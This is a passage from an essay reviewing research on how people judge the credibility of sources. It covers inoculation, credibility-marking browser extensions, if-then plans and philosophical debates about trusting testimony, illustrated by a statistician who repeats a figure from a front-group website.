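General lessons in reasoning also transfer poorly to situations unlike those in which people learned them. In one experiment with 183 economics students, one group had no instruction in critical thinking, and three groups had instruction followed by practice. During practice, one of those three groups was prompted to explain their reasoning to themselves, and another was prompted to bring to mind what they had just learned. Instruction improved the students' reasoning. But even if prompts to bring a lesson to mind help during practice, students will later have to notice for themselves when to use it.

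In *Effects of Self-Explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills* (2018), Lara van Peppen and colleagues found that students who had instruction and practice became better at avoiding bias on the kinds of problem they had worked on, but not on other kinds. An economist who has learned to avoid one statistical error may therefore still make a different one, and a course in statistics is unlikely to teach her to investigate publishers.

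Inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine, shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique, or explains how the technique works, so that they can recognise it when they meet it later. This could help with both noticing and method, because someone who knows what loaded language looks like has something specific to watch for.

Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested how long the benefit of one such lesson lasts. They built a browser extension in which a language model highlighted possible propaganda in news articles. Depending on the group, it also explained the technique, gave background information from other sources, or did both. About 300 people read one article with the extension and then another without it. Two other groups of about 100 people each never used the extension, but one of them read an overview of 14 propaganda techniques.

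People scored higher on a questionnaire about critical thinking when they had the extension. Their scores fell as soon as they read an article without it, and a week later there was no consistent difference between the groups. Those who had used the extension also felt more aware of propaganda, but they weren't significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. People read different articles with and without the extension, which may explain some of the drop. More importantly, everyone used it only once, so the experiment can't show what months of use would do.

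Repetition seems to help inoculation last. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. In the first, people read a message that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science, then saw the petition either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later. Some read the message again after 10 days. Across the five experiments, the effects of messages and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer. People seem to lose the benefit partly because they forget the lesson, so teachers have a reason to return to it.

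Another option is to leave the help in place. *NudgeCred* (Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues, 2021) describes a browser extension that marks news posts on Twitter. It fades posts from outside the mainstream media, and shows mainstream posts in yellow if other users have questioned them and in green if not. In an experiment with 430 people, these marks changed how credible the posts seemed, in the intended direction. The extension gives readers a better cue without requiring extra analysis, but it also makes them dependent on whoever decides which outlets count as mainstream.

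Some readers may not want such help. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, tested a more demanding tool on 18 people. It pointed out fallacies in online comments, suggested searches and posed questions. Participants paid closer attention to the comments, but some disliked the tool because it didn't suit what they wanted from the site or how they liked to think. Someone reading to relax may switch such a tool off.

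### Training better first answers

If people rarely override a default answer, changing the default may be more useful. Esther Boissin, Serge Caparos and colleagues tried this with the bat-and-ball problem in *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021). Participants answered each problem twice, first in a hurry while remembering a pattern and then at leisure, as in Bago and colleagues' experiment on headlines. Between two sets of problems, some participants read a short explanation of why the tempting answer is wrong and how to find the right one.

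After the explanation, many people who had previously got the problems wrong got them right, often on their first, hurried answer. This means the explanation had changed their intuition rather than simply taught them to correct themselves. The right answer now came to mind without their having to notice a trap or decide that the effort was worthwhile. The improvement was still there two months later.

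Training intuition this way would be harder for sources. Bat-and-ball problems have the same structure whatever the prices, so one method always works. No feature of a web page reliably separates an honest institute from a front group, so intuition has no reliable rule to learn. Even on other reasoning problems, training had mixed results. It improved first answers on problems that set a stereotype against a statistic, but it worked less well on syllogisms with believable conclusions, as the title of a 2023 follow-up, *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?*, suggests.

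Readers could perhaps make a habit of asking "Who runs this?" about any unfamiliar organization, rather than trying to train their first judgment of it. The question is appropriate whether or not the organization turns out to be honest.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, specifies in advance what a person will do in a particular situation. It takes the form "If X happens, I will do Y", whereas "I will check my sources more carefully" is only a goal. Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, argues that the plan makes the situation easier to notice and the action easier to start, since the person has already decided what to do.

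Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, people with a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. *The When and How of Planning* (2024), an analysis of 642 tests, found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people were motivated and rehearsed them.

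The effects can be smaller in practical terms. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations at work. About 33 percent of those who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated. The rate was about four percentage points higher among those whose reminder also prompted them to write down the date and time they would go.

For sources, the statistician might adopt this plan:

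*If I am about to repeat a claim from an unfamiliar site, I look up who runs it.*

The cue is something she does herself, so she is more likely to notice it than a publisher's name at the bottom of a page. It also reduces the number of sites she has to look up. Suppose she reads 30 articles a month from unfamiliar sites and repeats claims from two of them. At three minutes each, looking up every site would take an hour and a half, while looking up only those two would take six minutes. She would still believe some false claims that she never repeats, but she would check the claims that could mislead someone else.

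The plan would work best when she is writing an email or a slide, because she can stop before pasting in the sick-leave figure and look up the institute in a new tab. But she repeated the figure in conversation, a week after reading it. By then she may have forgotten where it came from, and she could hardly stop mid-sentence to search. She could add a second plan for conversations: "If I can't look it up, I say that I haven't checked it."

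"Unfamiliar" is also a weak cue, because the American College of Pediatricians doesn't feel unfamiliar to someone who mistakes it for the American Academy of Pediatrics. A better cue might be a site whose owner she can't name, since she would have to try to name the owner and would discover that she can't.

If-then plans can prompt people to check a source, but those who have never learned lateral reading will just check badly more often. The plan therefore also has to specify a good method, such as searching for the organisation, as the fact checkers did, rather than for the claim.

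There is little direct evidence on plans of this kind. In online experiments, *Combating Fake News Using Implementation Intentions* (2024) combined if-then plans with lessons about fake news, and participants shared less of it. But they formed their plans shortly before seeing the headlines, so they didn't have to remember the plans for weeks. Mark McDaniel and Michael Scullin reported in *Implementation Intention Encoding Does Not Automatize Prospective Memory Responding* (2010) that people with such plans still missed more of their cues when the main task became more demanding. A plan might therefore fail when the statistician is rushing to finish a presentation.

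A plan may become a habit with enough repetition. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple act daily in the same situation, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. Among those whose progress the researchers could model well, the act took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with estimates ranging from 18 to 254 days. The statistician would use her plan only twice a month, which is probably too seldom to form a habit. She could get more practice by looking up the publisher of every figure she puts in an email or a slide until the search takes only half a minute.

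## Is it irrational to rely on default judgements of credibility?

Even if the statistician looked up the publisher of every figure she repeats, she would still take most of what she knows on trust, as everyone does. Several philosophers and psychologists argue that this is rational. Their arguments make a strong case for trusting other people in general, but a weaker one for relying on the cues people use to decide whom to trust.

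### Nobody can check most of what they believe

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubts he has the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity at all.

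Suppose a doctor has evidence that a treatment works and her patient does not. Hardwig argues that the patient can rationally believe it works if he has good reasons to think the doctor has good reasons to believe it. The patient's reasons are about the doctor, though, and add nothing to the case for the treatment. A chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig points out that if we call the patient irrational anyway, we have to say that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of its knowledge.

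Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A person who asks a second expert about the first doesn't become independent again, because she then relies on both. By this standard, lateral reading is also a form of deference. For example, the fact checker who looked up the Employment Policies Institute took the word of a reference site and a *New York Times* reporter.

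However, Hardwig's layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has done the research, whereas the statistician had only a name and a chart. Hardwig accepts that phony experts will sometimes fool even careful people. He also thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has an interest in the outcome. Doubts about an expert's honesty or interests matter more to laypeople because the expert's colleagues can test the argument themselves. On Hardwig's view, the statistician has a reason to find out who pays for the institute before she relies on it.

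### Simple rules and limited time

Some psychologists defend the simple rules themselves. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein simulated people guessing which of two German cities was larger. Under one rule, they chose a city if it was the only one they recognised. If they recognised both, they went through clues, such as whether a city had a top football team, and stopped at the first one that favoured either city. This rule did about as well as a statistical method that weighed all the clues, while using less information.

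The rule of guessing that a city you recognize is larger than one you don't worked because people hear more about large cities than small ones. Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which people use it. By the same reasoning, preferring a source with a familiar name makes sense if familiar sources are usually more reliable.

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths start instead from people's limits, and treat good thinking as the best use of limited time and computation. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, explains that this theory predicts people will use a heuristic when further thought would add little information for the effort it takes, as in the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making. It also predicts they will choose the heuristic that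 comes closest to the ideal answer for the least work.

Limited time doesn't justify every shortcut. The Stanford fact checkers were faster and more accurate than the historians on two of the tasks, so studying a site's logo and references was not the best use of limited time, though it may have been the best method the historians knew.

Ecological rationality depends on results, but a person can reason well and still get a bad result. In *What does the CRT measure?*, Levy (2023) gives the example of a detective who accuses the wrong person because the evidence is misleading. Levy thinks something similar happens with the bat-and-ball problem, whose wording implicitly recommends the answer "10 cents". Some people accept this recommendation, much as new employees accept a default pension plan because they take it as advice. Since deferring to others is often rational, Levy argues, these people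 need not be reasoning badly.

As evidence, Levy cites a finding that people who give the tempting answers don't report more faith in intuition than people who give other wrong answers. In another study, people chose a wrong answer 27 percent of the time even when the tempting one wasn't among the options. These results suggest that people don't fail the test simply because they trust their intuition, but neither study shows that anyone took the wording as advice.

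### Do we need a reason to believe what people tell us?

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell us, not just statements in court. C. A. J. Coady argues in *Testimony* (1992) that we are entitled to believe what others say unless we have a reason not to. One argument for this view is that we clearly learn a great deal from other people but can't independently confirm that they are trustworthy, since most of the facts we would use to check them also came from other people. Without a default entitlement to believe, we would know very little.

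Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls this entitlement "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agrees that nobody could prove from scratch that testimony is generally reliable, because children have to trust adults to learn a language. But she thinks a listener only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and adults often have such grounds.

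In Fricker's account, a speaker is trustworthy if she is sincere and competent, meaning that she believes what she says and is in a position to be right about it. Listeners must always monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but this monitoring is mostly unconscious and requires only that they would notice a warning sign if there were one. So someone can ask a stranger for the time without investigating him first.

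Fricker's view also includes defaults. A listener can assume that a speaker is sincere as long as she stays alert and notices nothing suspicious. She can also assume competence, but only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, she needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker adds that when a mistake would matter a great deal, people are less ready to accept a claim without checking the speaker's credentials.

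By these standards, the statistician could believe a colleague who said he had cycled to work that morning, but she could not simply believe an unknown institute that said cyclists take a third fewer sick days.

### Can people tell who is lying?

Monitoring helps only if people can recognise the warning signs. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) argues that they usually can't. In reviews of lie-detection experiments, average accuracy was 54 to 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Liars tend to speak in a higher voice, give fewer details and move their hands less, but the differences are small and vary from person to person. People also watch for the wrong signs, such as avoiding eye contact, which doesn't appear to be related to lying.

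In the figures Michaelian uses, listeners judged 77.9 percent of honest statements to be honest, but also 65.1 percent of lies. Let *b* be the share of all statements that are honest. When a listener judges a statement to be honest, the chance that she is right is

0.779*b* / (0.779*b* + 0.651(1 − *b*))

Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and honest statements, which gives an accuracy of 54 percent. The other rows of the table apply the same rates to settings where more of the statements are honest, assuming that listeners don't change how they judge.

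| Share of statements that are honest | Right when believing everyone | Right when believing only those who seem honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.2% |

Monitoring improves the listener's beliefs only slightly, and she pays for it by rejecting 22 percent of honest statements.

Michaelian concludes that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust. Despite his title, he doesn't fully side with Coady, because he accepts a version of Fricker's argument that listeners need grounds for trust. But he denies that monitoring provides those grounds, so he is moderately pessimistic about how much we can know from testimony. Joseph Shieber, in *Against Credibility* (2012), also argues that the evidence on how speakers and listeners behave makes a monitoring requirement untenable.

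Fricker questioned in 2016 whether the experiments carry over to real life, according to Peter Graham, who defends them in *Deception detection research*. Listeners in a laboratory usually have to judge a speaker's behaviour on the spot. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered real lies, most said they had relied on other people's information or physical evidence. This supports Fricker's doubt about the experiments, but it doesn't support monitoring, because people seem to catch liars by finding things out elsewhere, often much later, which is more like lateral reading.

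The experiments also test only judgements of sincerity. Michaelian assumes, for the sake of argument, that people judge competence well. The historians' trust in the American College of Pediatricians suggests that people judge it less well than he assumes, at least for websites.

Finally, monitoring might have a value other than making beliefs more reliable. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that defenders of monitoring need to find such a value, because monitoring is redundant if reliability is all that matters. Fricker has a candidate, since she thinks people must be able to defend a belief to know it. Someone who has monitored a speaker can at least say that the speaker seemed normal. But this is a poor defence if liars seem normal nearly as often as honest people do.

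### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues offer a more optimistic account in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that humans have evolved several ways of guarding against misinformation, some for judging whether a source is competent and well-meaning and others for checking the content against what the listener already believes. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listening would eventually stop being worthwhile. Since people still communicate, they reason, listeners must have some protection. They compare this vigilance to walking down a busy street, where people trust others not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going, mostly without thinking about it.

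Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, replies that people are too bad at detecting lies for vigilance to be the main reason testimony is reliable. Drawing on research into animal signals, he argues that it is reliable mostly because speakers are usually honest. This is close to the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another.

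Poor lie detection is weaker evidence against the other kinds of vigilance. A person who can't tell from someone's face that he is lying may still notice that a claim contradicts something she knows, or remember who misled her last time. Even young children seem to check more after hearing false statements. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd report two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. Children who had heard false statements gathered more evidence before judging a claim on a new subject than those who had heard only true ones. The higher the proportion of false statements, the more they checked.

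But the children could tell that the statements were false, while someone who never discovers that a website has misled her gets no such warning. If Michaelian is right that communication stays reliable mainly because speakers are honest, readers are also least safe with sources that have little to lose by deceiving them. For example, a lobbying firm that deceives readers through an invented institute risks mainly the institute's reputation, so it has less to lose than a colleague who makes up a figure under his own name.

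### Do people trust the right sources?

Defaults are easier to defend if people tend to trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones, and with news they seem to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so they erred towards scepticism.

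An online version of the review, *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, cites evidence that the public's trust in news outlets correlates strongly with fact checkers' ratings in the United States and Europe. Reputation therefore seems a useful cue for well-known outlets, but it is less helpful for an institute the reader has never heard of.

A source's reliability is harder to work out from its answers alone. Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023), in *Whom to trust?*, ran three experiments with 72 people each. Participants judged whether the answers given to 288 difficult trivia questions were true or false. On two-thirds of the questions, they also saw how one of two supposed earlier participants had responded. One of these sources was right 83 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, no better than guessing. Afterwards, participants said which source had been more accurate.

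| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 48 easy questions, with both sources' responses | Studied the correct answers just before | Studied the correct answers a day before |
| Chose the better source | 66% | 40% | 39% |
| Chose the worse source | 34% | 8% | 15% |
| Chose "neither" | Not allowed | 51% | 46% |
| Relied more on the better source | No | Yes | No |

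The 66 percent in the first experiment includes lucky guesses, since participants had to choose one of the sources. When they could answer "neither", only about 40 percent identified the better source, although most of those who chose a source were right.

People also made little use of what they had learned. In two of the experiments, they copied both sources about equally. In the first, they had answered about 90 percent of the easy questions correctly themselves, so they had many chances to notice the worse source's mistakes. They relied more on the better source only when they had just studied the answers. Krogulska and colleagues treat this difference between the experiments as tentative.

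Copying the worse source may not have been foolish. Krogulska and colleagues point out that someone who would otherwise have guessed loses nothing by copying another guess. But a lobbying group's mistakes tend to favour its clients rather than fall at random, so a reader who copies them will end up misled in that direction.

Defaults can also be reasonable even when they lead people to overlook falsehoods. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* interprets the mistakes that Orchinik found people making in mostly true news feeds as a by-product of rational learning.

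An invented example shows why. Suppose a certain kind of surprising headline is five times as common among false stories as among true ones. If half of all stories are false, five out of six such headlines are false, and it makes sense to reject them. If only one story in 20 is false, the odds that such a headline is false are

(1/19) × 5 = 5/19

Of 24 such headlines, 5 are false and 19 true. A reader who believes them all makes 5 mistakes, while one who rejects them all makes 19. Believing them all is the better rule, even though it misses every falsehood. But people tend to carry the rule over to other settings, and it is a bad rule for a feed where half the stories are false.

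### When cues are cheap to copy

The cues in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation, such as whether a city has a football team, were not designed to mislead anyone about the city's size. Website publishers, by contrast, know what readers look for. Madhyastha notes that rules suited to an ordinary environment usually fail in one deliberately designed to mislead. A .org address and a tidy list of references are useful cues only as long as few dishonest publishers copy them. A famous author's name on a journal submission is harder to fake, though it may bias reviewers.

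Even a well-earned reputation can be an unreliable cue if others can impersonate the person who earned it. Northeastern University describes doctored videos in which the CNN presenter Wolf Blitzer seems to promote a diabetes drug and the CBS presenter Gayle King seems to endorse weight-loss products. Viewers who are fooled may have good reasons to trust these presenters, but they mistakenly believe that the presenters are really speaking.

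Madhyastha has built a mathematical model of readers with limited memory and attention. Before such a reader considers the claim itself, her belief that it is true is

γ × [*p* × β/(β + 1) + 0.5 × 1/(β + 1)] + 0.5 × (1 − γ)

Here *p* is the probability she would give the claim if she used all her background knowledge, β is how much of that knowledge she keeps in mind, and γ is how credible the source seems, from 0 to 1. If *p* is 0.9 and β is 1, the part in square brackets is 0.7. Her belief is then 0.54, close to "I don't know", if the source seems barely credible (γ = 0.2), and 0.70 if it seems fully credible (γ = 1). A dubious site that copies the look of a respected institute could therefore raise her belief without giving her any evidence.

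Results from the model also suggest that noticing who made a claim can make readers' judgements less accurate. Madhyastha tested simulated readers on political statements that fact checkers had already rated, including 427 that seemed to report what someone else had said or believed. On these, readers who ignored the attribution had an average error of 0.45, where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. Readers who noted the speaker but not the speaker's motives did worse, at 0.51. Those who also considered why the speaker would make the claim did best, at 0.34.

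These readers were simulated, and the model assumes, rather than tests, that heuristics fail in misleading environments. But some real students in the biology class made a similar mistake when they trusted an organisation because Exxon Mobil funded it.

### Good policies and bad judgements

A good general policy will sometimes produce a false belief. Trusting professional-looking organisations probably saves the statistician a lot of time and seldom misleads her. If the National Institute for Commuter Health turns out to be a front for a bicycle manufacturer, her policy may still be good. She would be like Levy's detective, who reasoned well from misleading evidence.

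But a good policy doesn't justify every judgement that follows from it. To use invented numbers, suppose professional-looking websites are right 95 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time when a claim would help someone sell something. If the statistician realises that the sick-leave figure would help to sell bicycles, the 60 percent rate applies. She would be ignoring something she knows if she kept trusting the page because such pages are usually right.

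What she does with the belief also matters. She could reasonably accept the figure while on the train but, given Fricker's point about the consequences of mistakes, still need to check it before putting it in a report to the board. The historians at Stanford had less excuse than she did for trusting a logo, because their task was to judge the site.
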